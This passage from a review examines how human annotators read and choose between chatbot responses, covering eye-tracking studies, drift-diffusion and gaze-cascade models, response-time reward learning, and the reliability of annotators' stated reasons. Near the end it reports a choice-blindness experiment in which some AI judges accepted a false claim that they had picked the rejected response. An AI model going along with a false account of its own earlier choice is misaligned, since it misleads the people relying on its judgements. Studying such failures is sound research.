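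He and colleagues also used existing labels for their main analysis, though their participants agreed with those labels much more often, in 80% of cases. They predicted that people would spend less time per pixel on better texts, because good writing reads smoothly. Instead, people spent more time per pixel on texts with better labels (the coefficient for the logarithm of time per pixel was +0.885). The paper nevertheless presents this as support for the hypothesis and explains the longer time as a sign of engagement.

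The other two predictions He et al. made about single measures matched the results. Better texts had more backward eye movements (coefficient +0.015) and less total fixation time (−0.519). He et al. attribute the shorter fixation time to good texts taking less effort to read. But if longer looking can be interpreted as engagement on one measure and effort on another, almost any result would fit the theory. Slow reading should increase both time per pixel and total fixation time, so the opposite signs probably reflect something else, such as how much of the screen the better and worse texts filled.

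All these relationships are weak. Time per pixel accounted for 6.4% of the variation in the labels, backward eye movements for 3.3% and fixation time for 1.3%. Together, the three measures accounted for 9.9%. A measure of how predictable the text was to a language model, which requires no eye tracking, accounted for 6.2%.

The significance tests also make the evidence look stronger than it is. He et al. report a p-value of less than two in a billion for time per pixel. Their statistical model allows for differences between participants and between the language models that wrote the texts, but not for differences between individual texts. Many people read each text, but there were only 39 texts, so a few unusual ones could produce the whole pattern. Adding more readers of the same texts wouldn't rule this out. In OASST-ETC, the tests treat 326 pairs as independent, although they came from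 only 24 people.

The most direct evidence on attention and preference comes from PreferRead and IFLLM, where "preferred" refers to the annotator's own choice. In both, annotators gave more attention to the response they chose. They may have kept reading because they liked it, or come to like it because they read more of it.

### How well do reading records predict the choice?

A useful test of this link is whether a model predicts the annotator's choice better with the reading records and the text than with the text alone. In IFLLM, the text alone barely helped. Chang and colleagues asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B, to pick the better answer. The models' picks matched the workers' choices 53% and 55% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A smaller language model trained on the workers' labels reached about 55%. Chang and colleagues point out that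 the answers came from capable models and rarely contained errors obvious to someone new to the topic.

The researchers then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on the lengths of the question and answers and on measures from the gaze and mouse records, such as viewing time and the furthest character reached. It predicted 60.7% of choices correctly using all of these measures, and 64.2% using only the 50 most useful. The paper's main reported improvement, from 55% to 64%, is based on the second result.

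The headline figure is probably too high. Chang and colleagues chose the 50 measures using all 695 comparisons, including those they later used to test the model, so measures that fit the test cases by chance were more likely to be included. The model with all measures avoids this problem, so its gain of about five percentage points, or about 36 more correct predictions out of 695, is a safer estimate.

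The model also shows which behaviour goes with a preference. The further a worker read into the right-hand response, the more likely the model was to predict that they preferred it. The effect levelled off for workers who had read very little or nearly everything. Chang and colleagues conclude that people who like a response tend to finish it. But workers can read further into a longer response, so this measure partly captures length. Some of the other measures include time when the worker was already marking a preference or typing the next question, so they may count looks that came after the decision.

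He and colleagues ran a similar test with their participants' own ratings. Among pairs where the participant strongly preferred one text, a model that used only the text correctly predicted 60.1% of choices. Adding time per pixel and fixation time raised this to 63.9%. Strong preferences made up about 30% of the data, or nearly 150 pairs, so the gain was five or six more correct predictions. When they trained and tested on all pairs, including weak preferences and ties, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 51.7% at best.

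Both groups found gains, which suggests that reading records contain some information about the annotator's choice. But even with the higher IFLLM figure, the model is wrong about more than a third of comparisons.

### Do annotators who read differently disagree?

If careless reading makes labels unreliable, annotators who agree should read differently from annotators who don't. De Langis and colleagues tested this by pairing the three people who judged each item and comparing pairs who chose the same response with pairs who didn't.

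Annotators who agreed re-read more often. Annotators who disagreed looped between the two responses more often and followed longer paths, averaging 2.56 steps against 2.42. They were also slower, at 338 ms per word against 315, a difference of about six seconds in a minute and a half for two responses of average length.

De Langis and colleagues suggest that a single return to a section is a careful check, while repeated switching is a sign of indecision. This would reconcile the two results, which seem to conflict because every return makes the path longer. The explanation is plausible, but hard items could also account for much of the pattern. When two responses are close in quality, people take longer, switch more and disagree more, however conscientious they are, so slow reading is then a sign of a difficult item and little evidence about the annotator.

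The differences are also too small to identify individual bad labels. With about 3,000 pairs of annotators, the result for re-reading corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.06. That would mean, for example, re-reading in about 56% of cases where annotators agreed and 50% where they disagreed. The differences in path length and speed are each a little over a tenth of a standard deviation.

The pairs aren't independent either. Each annotator judged ten items alongside two other people, and so appears in up to 20 pairs. With only two responses to choose from, three annotators either all agree or split two against one, so one person's unusual choice creates two disagreements. De Langis and colleagues corrected for running several tests but not for these repeated measurements, so results with p-values of 0.001 to 0.006 might be less reliable than they look.

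Pairs of annotators who agreed also overlapped slightly more in the words they dwelt on (0.16) than pairs who disagreed (0.13), but the difference wasn't significant after correction. Overlap is the number of words both annotators dwelt on divided by the number that at least one did. Both values are low, since two people who each picked 28 words out of 100 at random would also score about 0.16. So annotators can reach the same label while dwelling on largely different words. Sharing a stated reason wasn't clearly associated with agreement either, although the result was close to significant (p = 0.055).

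Word coverage, the measure most directly related to skipping, did not differ detectably between annotators who agreed (58% on average) and those who disagreed (57%). De Langis and colleagues take this to mean that skimming doesn't necessarily harm annotation quality, but they acknowledge that annotators who skip the end of a response could miss something relevant.

The result is evidence against the idea that annotators who read less choose more or less at random, since they would then agree with others less often. But the comparison leaves out the 1.9% of trials with coverage below 10%, which the researchers had already removed. It also looks at how much annotators read on average, not whether one saw a passage that another missed.

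More importantly, researchers can't tell from agreement whether skipping leads to wrong labels, because two annotators who both stop early will both miss a false claim in the last paragraph. Skipping could be harmless if the first half of a response is usually enough to tell which response is better. To find out, researchers would have to put something decisive near the end of a response and check whether annotators who skip it choose differently from those who read it, which none of these four groups did.

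## How does comparing two responses end in a choice?

Psychologists usually say that a person choosing between two options accumulates evidence for each, one consideration at a time, and decides once the evidence favours one option strongly enough. The usual model of this process leads to the same choice formula that developers use to train reward models. But researchers have tested the model mainly on choices between snacks, faces and other pictures, which people compare within seconds, so it may fit choices between long chatbot answers less well.

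### The drift-diffusion model

The standard version is the drift-diffusion model, which represents the comparison as a running tally that starts at zero. In the beef patties example, evidence for the mayonnaise response moves the tally up and evidence for the teriyaki response moves it down. The annotator chooses the mayonnaise response if the tally reaches the upper bound, +a, first, and the teriyaki response if it reaches the lower bound, −a, first.

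The tally moves at an average rate v, the drift, which is larger the more the annotator prefers one response. Random noise of strength σ also pushes it up and down, so the same annotator can end up at different bounds on different days. If the annotator prefers mayonnaise, then

P(picks mayonnaise) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/σ²))

Mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/σ²)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which is close to its input when the input is small and levels off at 1. With a = σ = 1 and v = 0.5, the probability is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 73%, and the mean time is 2 × tanh(0.5), or 0.92 time units. Other drifts give:

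| Drift v | Picks the preferred response | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

The choice formula has the Bradley–Terry form, with 2av/σ² as the difference between the two scores. A score difference learned from labels therefore combines how strongly the annotator prefers a response (v) with how much evidence they require before they click (a). Suppose a careful annotator has a mild preference (a = 2, v = 0.5) and a hasty one has a stronger preference (a = 1, v = 1). Both pick their preferred response 88% of the time, so their labels look the same, although the careful annotator takes 3.05 time units on average and the hasty one takes 0.76. Paying annotators per task probably pushes them to require less evidence.

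Response time also helps when preferences are strong. At drifts of 2 and 3, annotators nearly always give the same label, so a developer would need hundreds of labels to tell the two drifts apart, but the mean response time differs by almost a third. Response time helps less when preferences are weak, because between drifts of 0.1 and 0.5 the choices change a lot while the mean time hardly changes. A single response time is a poor guide to preference strength. At these weak drifts, individual times have a standard deviation of about 0.75 to 0.8 units, ten times the difference between the two means.

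A fast click is a sign of a clear-cut pair, but it doesn't show that the annotator picked the right response. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that decision times in the basic model have the same distribution whichever option the annotator chooses. So within one pair, fast clicks are no more likely than slow ones to go to the preferred response.

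### Adding gaze to the model

The basic model ignores where the person is looking. Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, proposed a version in which the option being looked at gains evidence faster. If r is the value of an option, the tally changes in each millisecond by

d × (r_left − θ × r_right) + noise, while the person looks left

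d × (θ × r_left − r_right) + noise, while the person looks right

The constant d sets the speed, and θ sets how much the option out of view still counts, from not at all at θ = 0 to fully at θ = 1, where gaze makes no difference.

Suppose an annotator values the mayonnaise response at 6 and the teriyaki response at 5, and θ is 0.3. While they look at mayonnaise, the tally moves towards it at a rate of 6 − 0.3 × 5 = 4.5. While they look at teriyaki, it moves the other way at 5 − 0.3 × 6 = 3.2. If they divide their time equally, the tally moves towards mayonnaise on average. If they spend 60% of the time on teriyaki, it moves towards teriyaki at an average rate of 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.4 × 4.5 = 0.12, and they will more often choose the response they value less.

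To test the model, Krajbich and colleagues had 39 hungry students rate 70 snacks and then make 100 choices between pairs while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The students ate one of the snacks they had chosen, so they had a reason to choose carefully. The best fit for the whole group was θ = 0.3. Fits for individual students averaged 0.52 and varied widely, but 35 of the 39 were below 1.

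The students' choices also showed the biases the model predicts. With the ratings held equal, students were more likely to choose the snack they had looked at longer or last. Students who tended to look left first chose the left snack more often. The first look was no more likely to go to the higher-rated snack than to the other, which suggests that its direction had little to do with preference.

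In this model, looking longer at an option makes a person more likely to choose it only if the option has some appeal. *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* cites studies in which people chose unpleasant items less often the longer they looked at them. An annotator who looks longer at the worse of two bad answers may therefore become less likely to choose it.

### The gaze cascade

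Shortly before people choose, they look more and more at the option they are about to pick. Shimojo, Simion and colleagues (2003), in *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference*, named this the gaze cascade. They showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Simion's doctoral thesis, *Orienting and Preference* (2005), includes the study and reports how often, at each moment before the key press, people were looking at the face they went on to choose. This started near 50% and rose to as much as 83% when the two faces had similar attractiveness ratings.

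Shimojo and colleagues explained the rise as a loop in which people look longer at what they like, and like it more because they look at it. If so, controlling where people look should change what they choose. In a second experiment, the two faces appeared alternately on the left and right of the screen, one for 900 ms at a time and the other for 300 ms. After six repetitions, people chose the longer-shown face 59% of the time. When people kept their eyes still, they chose it 46% or 50% of the time, depending on where the faces appeared. When they moved their eyes but judged which face was rounder, they chose the longer-shown face 52% of the time.

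This is evidence that moving the eyes to a face affects which one people choose, beyond the effect of seeing it for longer. But the samples were small, with five people in most of the cascade tasks and 10 to 15 in each version of the second experiment. People's gaze also shifted towards the face they chose when they had to pick the rounder or the *less* attractive one. The shift was weaker in these tasks, but a loop of looking and liking can't explain why people look more and more at a face they are about to pick as the less attractive.

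### Does gaze shape the preference or follow it?

One explanation for this shift is that people have already decided and look at their choice while they press the key. Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026) tested this explanation in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* by reanalysing data from six snack-choice studies, including the 2010 experiment. Krajbich had previously led the work on the gaze-weighted model, a rival explanation.

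They checked two predictions of the gaze-weighted model:

1. **The last look should matter more when both snacks are appealing.** Gaze multiplies value, so it has more to work with when values are high. For two snacks rated 2, a look moves the tally at 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.4, and for two snacks rated 8, at 5.6. In the four datasets with the necessary records, the link between last look and choice did not grow with the ratings.
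2. **People who choose the snack they rated lower should have looked at it especially long.** Such a snack would have needed help from gaze to win. In every dataset, the extra looking time for the chosen snack was about the same whether or not the choice matched the ratings.

Zylberberg and colleagues then built a model in which gaze has no influence on the choice. The eyes move to the chosen snack about a third of a second after the tally reaches a bound, usually before the person presses the key. Each eye movement is sudden, but its timing varies, so averaging over many trials gives the smooth rise of the cascade. The model reproduced the cascade even though the researchers had fitted it only to choices and response times. It also predicts that people will look at the chosen snack even more just after the key press, which most participants did.

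The rival model, however, underestimates how strongly total looking time correlates with choice. It also doesn't explain why, in trials with only two or three looks, people were more likely to choose the snack they looked at first if that look was longer. Zylberberg and colleagues combined the two models, but the combination still didn't explain this second finding. They conclude that where people look before responding probably reflects both the process of deciding and a decision they have already made.

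Experiments that control attention are better evidence on cause and effect. *A Meta-Analysis On the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (2020) pools 18 articles on such experiments and finds that people chose the option their attention was directed to 53.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 52.4% to 54.3%), against 50% by chance. Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017), in *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, also shifted people's choices by directing their attention, in a task where people judged what they saw rather than what they liked. Brain imaging is also consistent with an influence of gaze. *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* reports that looking at an option amplified signals of its accumulated value, although this doesn't establish that gaze changed the choice.

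Gaze probably influences choices, but only by a few percentage points, far less than a 70% discount on the option not being looked at would suggest. For two equally good responses, the meta-analysis implies that the one that gets more attention receives about three extra labels in a hundred. This adds a little noise to the labels if attention falls at random, and creates a bias only if some kinds of response regularly attract more attention.

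### Choosing between AI-generated images

*Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of these ideas on preference labels. Thirty people each judged 60 pairs of AI-generated images with the prompt on the screen. They had no time limit and no instructions on what makes an image better. After each choice, they rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The researchers had removed images with severe flaws, so most choices involved subtle differences.

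The cascade appeared here too. Participants looked at the images about equally until roughly one second before they pressed the key. At the key press, they were looking at the image they chose about 80% of the time. The shift toward the chosen image was similar whether or not they felt confident.

Papadopoulos and colleagues then trained a simple statistical model to predict the choice from gaze. With only the location of the last fixation, the model was 76% accurate, and adding all the other measures didn't improve on that. With the other measures but not the last fixation, it was 67.6% accurate. The location of the first fixation didn't help predict the choice.

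The researchers take the 67.6% as a sign that a preference builds up throughout the trial, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because the total looking times include the final second. Participants looked at the chosen image for 2.30 seconds on average and at the other for 2.13, a difference of 0.17 seconds. If the share of gaze on the chosen image rises steadily from 50% to 80% during the last second, it averages 65%, against 35% for the other image. That gives the chosen image an advantage of up to 0.3 seconds, depending on how much of that second participants spend looking at the images. The final second could therefore account for the whole difference. A better test would exclude that second from every measure.

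Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to separate high-confidence choices from the rest. They excluded one participant who almost always reported high confidence.

| Measure | Accuracy | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing "uncertain" | 55.0% | none |
| Response time | 58.1% | 0.66 |
| All gaze measures | 62.4% | 0.67 |
| Switches between the two images | 66.1% | 0.70 |

The ranking score is the chance that the model rates a random confident choice as more confident than a random uncertain one, so guessing would score 0.5. Accuracy is eight percentage points higher with switching than with response time, but the gap in ranking score is small. This suggests that response time contains nearly as much information as switching, but that the model's cutoff between confident and uncertain choices was worse for response time.

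People switched between the responses more often per second when they were unsure (0.38 times) than when they were confident (0.31), so the number of switches doesn't just reflect how long a trial lasted. This resembles the finding that annotators who disagreed about a text had looped between the responses more often. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest using switches to give confident labels more weight, and to drop uncertain ones or send them for a second opinion. With 66% accuracy, about a third of the choices would end up in the wrong group, so sending the labels judged uncertain for review seems safer than dropping them.

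### Learning preferences from response times

Response time is much cheaper to record than gaze, and several groups have developed ways to train on it. Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, start from a simple consequence of the drift-diffusion formulas. If choosing one option counts as +1 and choosing the other as −1, the average choice divided by the average decision time equals v/a, the drift relative to the bound. In the earlier example, this ratio is 0.25 for the careful annotator and 1 for the hasty one, although their labels look the same.

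Li and colleagues used this ratio in a system that looks for a person's favourite option within a limited time, and it made fewer mistakes than a system that used only choices. For the tests, they fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of real choices and response times, then simulated that participant's answers, so the tests assume that the model is right. They warn that response times may be unreliable in crowdsourcing, where workers' attention varies.

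Another difficulty is that some people answer faster than others, so Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, compare response times only within groups, such as the choices of a single annotator. Within each group, they train the reward model to give larger score differences to the comparisons that were answered faster. On artificial data with simulated response times, the method needed 61 to 83% as many comparisons as standard Bradley–Terry training to do equally well. On language data, they measured the strength of preferences by agreement between annotators instead of response time.

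Response times could also help when annotators have different tastes. Suppose seven out of ten annotators mildly prefer response A (v = 0.5) and three strongly prefer B (v = −3), with a = σ = 1. A then gets 51% of the labels, but the average drift is −0.55, which favours B. Choices alone can't show which response the average drift favours, because a different mix of annotators could produce the same 51%. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues prove in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) that choices and response times together can recover the average drift, even if each annotator makes only one choice and remains anonymous. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that a model can adapt to new annotators using labels with response times, but not always using labels alone.

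The proof by Echenique and colleagues assumes that all annotators share the same bound. Otherwise, someone who clicks quickly because they are in a hurry looks like someone with a strong preference, and gets more influence over the result. The method also lets three people with strong preferences outweigh seven with mild ones. Echenique and colleagues defend this on utilitarian grounds, but a developer who thinks each annotator should have an equal vote would reject it. The researchers tested the method on artificial data and on choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. They note that standard datasets for training language models don't yet include response times.

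### From pictures to long texts

The biggest obstacle to using these results on text is reading time. A response time consists of decision time plus non-decision time, which covers taking in the options and pressing the key. Li and colleagues treat non-decision time as constant for each person, which is reasonable when the options are snacks. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) trained reward models on image preferences, and they warn that non-decision time in language tasks may depend on the text. Their training method limits the effect of small errors in the assumed non-decision time, but with long responses the errors could be large.

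At the PreferRead annotators' reading speed, 20 extra words add more than six seconds, about as much as the gap in response time between those who agreed and those who disagreed. Raw response times would therefore mostly measure length, and anyone who relied on them would conclude that people have weaker preferences between long answers. Comparing times only between pairs of similar length would help, but annotators also differ in how much they skip.

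Text also changes how evidence arrives. Someone comparing two snacks can recognise both almost at once, so constant drift is a fair approximation. With two long responses, the annotator gets most of the evidence about the second only after reading some or all of the first, and a single false claim can suddenly reverse the tally. In the model, an annotator stops once the tally reaches a bound, which would explain why some text goes unread. This fits the finding that annotators skip more of the response they reject. But the formulas for choice and time assume constant drift, so they would need changes before they could be applied to reading.

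The findings on gaze also may not carry over to text. People look at a snack mostly to evaluate it, but they look at a text mainly to find out what it says. Longer texts take longer to read whatever their quality, so if the gaze-weighted model applied unchanged, longer responses would gain an advantage from their length alone. The experiments on snacks and images can't show whether this happens.

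Comparing responses probably resembles choosing snacks most closely at the end of the process. In PreferRead, annotators who re-read anything usually went back to their chosen response last, much as people look at a chosen snack before pressing the key. Like the snack choosers, they may already have decided by then. To study deciding separately from reading, a researcher could start measuring when an annotator first reaches the end of the second response, and record the time and the number of switches between responses until the click. This would work only for annotators who get that far, and would miss any decision they made while reading.

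## Can annotators say why they chose?

Annotators can often say what they noticed in a response, but they are less reliable about what made them choose it. Researchers collect stated reasons in four ways. The cheapest is a list of reasons to tick, which de Langis and colleagues used in PreferRead. Ticked reasons are easy to count, but they cover only what the researchers thought to include. Annotators can also explain their choice in their own words, but many write something too vague to use. The other two ways give far more detail. A researcher records annotators as they think aloud during the comparison, or as they try to recall their thoughts afterwards.

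### Plausible reasons and real causes

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) make the best-known case against trusting people's explanations of their choices. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered, though Nisbett and Wilson accept that some may have denied it to avoid looking silly.

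Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their choices by judging what could plausibly have caused them, not by remembering how they decided. To test this, Nisbett and Bellows had women read the file of someone applying to be a crisis counsellor. The files varied in five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and estimated how much each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who saw no file, guessed how such details would affect their own ratings.

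| Rating | Correlation of readers' estimates with the real effects | Correlation of readers' estimates with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Each correlation is based on only five details, so the low ones are imprecise. But the readers' estimates were close to the outsiders' guesses whether or not the readers were right. On intelligence, where the readers' estimates were accurate, the outsiders' guesses were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

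Researchers rarely check whether annotators' stated reasons for preference labels differ from what someone who had never seen the responses would guess. Such a person might also guess, for example, that an annotator chose a response because it was more accurate. Detailed instructions make it harder to tell whether annotators have insight into their choices. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to describe their judgements correctly when they have learned explicit rules for making them, but those people may only be repeating the rules.

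Asking about a particular influence can produce the opposite error. In another of their studies, some people watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% said it had lowered at least one rating. Tick-boxes carry the same risk. An annotator who wouldn't think to write "it had bullet points" might tick "formatting" because it sounds plausible, even if the bullet points had no effect.

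Nisbett and Wilson say they looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Their studies show that people can confidently give false reasons, but are a poor guide to how often they do.

### When reports are sound

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that how accurately people report their thinking depends on what they are asked. In their account, people can report a thought they paid attention to while it is still in short-term memory, and sometimes soon afterwards. They can't report steps they never paid attention to, such as how they recognised a word, or steps that practice has made automatic. When asked about these steps, they have to infer an answer.

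In one example, a boy played a wheel of fortune in which patterns signalled whether he would win. He could predict the wins, but said he didn't know how the patterns differed. When the experimenters pressed him, he gave a description that didn't match the real signals. Annotators are under similar pressure when the annotation page requires them to fill in a text box.

People explain their choices much more accurately when they are following a rule they have in mind. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people's reasons matched where they had put the card in all but 2 of 1,962 trials. Ericsson and Simon also point out that many of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed questioned people some time after the event, and that people could answer the questions without remembering anything.

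The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they were attending to, what they currently think of something, and some of the intermediate results of their thinking. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread the stockings study, because it concerns the causes of a choice and not people's awareness of the process of deciding. An annotator could therefore be right that they noticed a dead link and then thought less of the response, but wrong that the link determined their choice.

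For a developer, though, the causes of these choices matter most. If annotators pick longer responses because they are longer, a reward model can learn to reward length even if every annotator sincerely reports choosing the more informative answer. If an annotator never mentions length, that is also only weak evidence that length had no influence. Ericsson and Simon accept that reports are often incomplete, and argue only that the gaps don't discredit what the reports do contain.

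Ericsson and Simon cite a comparison in which people evaluated and censored their ideas more when they wrote them down than when they said them aloud. Annotators may therefore omit embarrassing reasons, such as having lost patience with a long answer, more often in writing than in speech.

### Thinking aloud during and after a task

Reporting thoughts as they occur leaves less time to forget or invent them, but it can change how people do the task. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, gave 24 students four kinds of problem: three-digit sums, anagrams, picture puzzles and choices between two gambles. Thinking aloud raised accuracy on the gambles by 20 percentage points, lowered it on the sums by 14, and had no significant effect on it in the other two tasks. It also made people 22% slower on the gambles and 44% slower on the anagrams.

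Choosing between gambles is the closest of the four tasks to a preference judgement, although it had a correct answer, the gamble with the higher expected payoff. Russo and colleagues suspect that people made more effort because someone was listening. An annotator who thinks aloud may likewise read more carefully than one who works alone and is paid by the task. Their report could then accurately describe a judgement that was more careful than usual. But the effect doesn't appear in every task. *Methodological issues in judgment and decision‐making research* reports that thinking aloud slowed people down without changing what information they looked up or how accurate their judgements were.

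Asking people for their thoughts after a task avoids interrupting it but loses information. Russo and colleagues also had students solve problems silently and then recall their thoughts. When recalling with only their answer in view, students made 4.6 statements per picture puzzle, compared with 17.7 when they thought aloud. For the sums, they made 7.6, compared with 10.1.

Students recovered some of the missing statements when they were shown the problem again, but perhaps not from memory. For the sums, they made 13.3 statements, more than when they thought aloud. The paper's text describes this change as a decrease, but its counts show an increase. The researchers suspect that students were partly redoing the sum and reporting the new steps as old ones. Some of the extra statements could also be real thoughts that students had been too busy to say while adding.

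In a third version, students watched a replay of their own eye movements. In three tasks, they made about as many statements as when thinking aloud, or more. In the picture puzzles, they made slightly fewer. But they were asked to explain *why* they looked where they did, which encourages people to come up with theories about themselves. Russo and colleagues therefore advise treating these reports sceptically. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) also favours reports made during a decision, finding that they contained more and gave more insight into the steps than later reports.

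### Five minutes of reasons for a one-minute choice

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a replay with preference labels. Its 32 professional annotators judged pairs of responses from the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF. Each part had 21 annotators, ten of whom worked on both. Each annotator judged 100 pairs per part, choosing either response or "neutral".

A judgement took 56 to 57 seconds on average, excluding pauses of more than 30 seconds. Annotators then watched a replay of their mouse movements, clicks and scrolling, and explained aloud how they understood the conversation, what they thought of each response, and how they reached the final judgement. This took about 5.1 minutes per pair for harmlessness and 4.6 for helpfulness.

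People can think faster than they speak, so a long explanation may still describe how an annotator chose. But explaining at length also gives annotators time to notice things they missed and to make a hesitant choice sound clearer than it was. He, Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may partly rationalise the decisions.

They then tested whether the explanations help predict a person's other judgements. They gave a language model one to eight examples of an annotator's work and had it predict that annotator's answers on 60 other pairs. The examples contained either the judgements alone or the judgements with spoken reasoning, process data or both. The figures below are averages across four language models and, where examples were given, across the different numbers of examples.

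| What the model saw | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Judgements only | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Judgements and process data | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Judgements, process data and reasoning | 46.9% | 51.0% |
| Judgements and reasoning | 50.5% | 53.7% |

Adding reasoning to the judgements improved accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points for helpfulness. The 1.6-point gain for harmlessness was not statistically significant. Process data made the predictions slightly worse, perhaps because the model received it as a raw list of events.

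The best recommended setup, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and reasoning, was right 58.1% of the time for harmlessness and 55.8% for helpfulness, which is 9.9 and 5.8 points better than the same model without examples. But the researchers tried 64 setups, so the best one will look better partly by luck. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only three of the 64 differences remained significant for harmlessness and none for helpfulness.

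Always guessing an annotator's most frequent answer would be right about 50% of the time for harmlessness and 47% for helpfulness. Averaged over all setups, the language models were not significantly better than this. The setups with reasoning beat it by less than a percentage point for harmlessness and about seven points for helpfulness, so the evidence that reasoning provides useful information about an individual comes mostly from helpfulness.

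An annotator's stated reasoning can be useful even if it isn't a true account of the choice. An annotator who says they chose a recipe for its exact quantities may have chosen it for its length and thought of the quantities later. The explanation could still reveal that they value precision, which would help predict their other choices. It could also help by pointing the language model to relevant parts of the text. To separate these possibilities, researchers could apply Nisbett and Wilson's outsider test to labels by asking a second annotator to explain the first one's label and checking whether that explanation predicts the first annotator's choices equally well.

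### Inferring the missing reasoning

Most datasets don't include annotators' reasons, so some researchers have a language model supply them. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) started with human ratings of stories, essays, summaries, translations and chatbot responses. They had a language model reason about each item sixteen separate times, ending each time with a rating. They kept the first piece of reasoning whose rating matched the human's.

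Training a smaller model on this inferred reasoning brought its ratings closer to human ones. The average rank correlation between them rose from 0.20 to 0.28, where 1 means both sets of ratings put the items in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Training on the ratings alone gave a correlation of 0.19. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the inferred reasoning resembles what the human raters had been thinking.

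A matching rating is weak evidence that a model's reason matches the annotator's. On a five-point scale, a model guessing at random would match the annotator's rating at least once in sixteen attempts 97% of the time. With two responses to choose from, it would match on the first attempt half the time. A model can also reach the same answer for a different reason, for instance by preferring the mayonnaise response for its extra recipes when the annotator liked the joke about weapons.

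Zhang and colleagues also tried showing the model the human rating first and asking it to justify that rating. They used the resulting explanations to rewrite the rating instructions for other models. For the correctness of chatbot responses, this did about as well as the original method by rank correlation (0.376 against 0.370), although its average error was larger. So explanations written to fit a known answer can still be useful for training or instructing a model.

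### Explaining a choice they didn't make

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested what happens when annotators have to justify the response they rejected. The experiment adapts earlier work on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the switches at the time.

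Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, Wu showed participants a single response on a new page, said it was the one they had selected, and asked them to explain why it was better. On four of the 20 trials, it was the response they had rejected. The page didn't label the response "A" or "B" or show the other one for comparison.

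Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. All 18 were caught by 11 people, who noticed about two in five of their own swaps, while the other 39 reported none. Participants counted as noticing only if they explicitly objected to the swap, not if they only criticised the response on the page.

To trace where the justifications came from, Wu gave several AI raters each justification with its prompt and both responses, and asked which response the justification described. Wu also reports a manual check of the classifications.

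| Content of the justification | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that this was not the chosen response | 18 | 9% |
| Fits the original choice | 69 | 34.5% |
| Fits the swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to trace to either | 71 | 35.5% |

In one trial, the prompt asked why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The participant chose a response that explained the link with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly stated that Lucifer *is* a planet, and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised this response as specific and accurate, and cited the claim about brightness.

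This is good evidence that people can give a fluent, detailed reason that didn't cause their choice, since a participant can't have chosen the first response because of a claim that appears only in the second. It doesn't show that people invent reasons as often on ordinary trials, where they see the response they picked and a remembered reason looks the same as an invented one.

Excluding explicit objections, the raters could trace 111 justifications to one response, and 62% of these described the response the participant had really chosen, even though the other was on the screen. These participants seem to have remembered something about their choice. They may have noticed the swap and said nothing, or written their reason without reading the page. The exact split is uncertain because Wu classified only the swapped trials. Classifying ordinary trials too would have shown how often the raters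 trace a justification to the wrong response.

Forty percent of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation. Eleven objected during the task, and another nine described it only in a questionnaire afterwards. Some of these nine may have suspected it at the time without saying so, while others may have worked it out only when the questions prompted them.

Wu also told fifteen AI judges that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, but for some models this depended on having their earlier reasoning in the conversation. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 1.5% of the time with that reasoning and 51.7% of the time without it.

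### Does missing the swap make the label unreliable?

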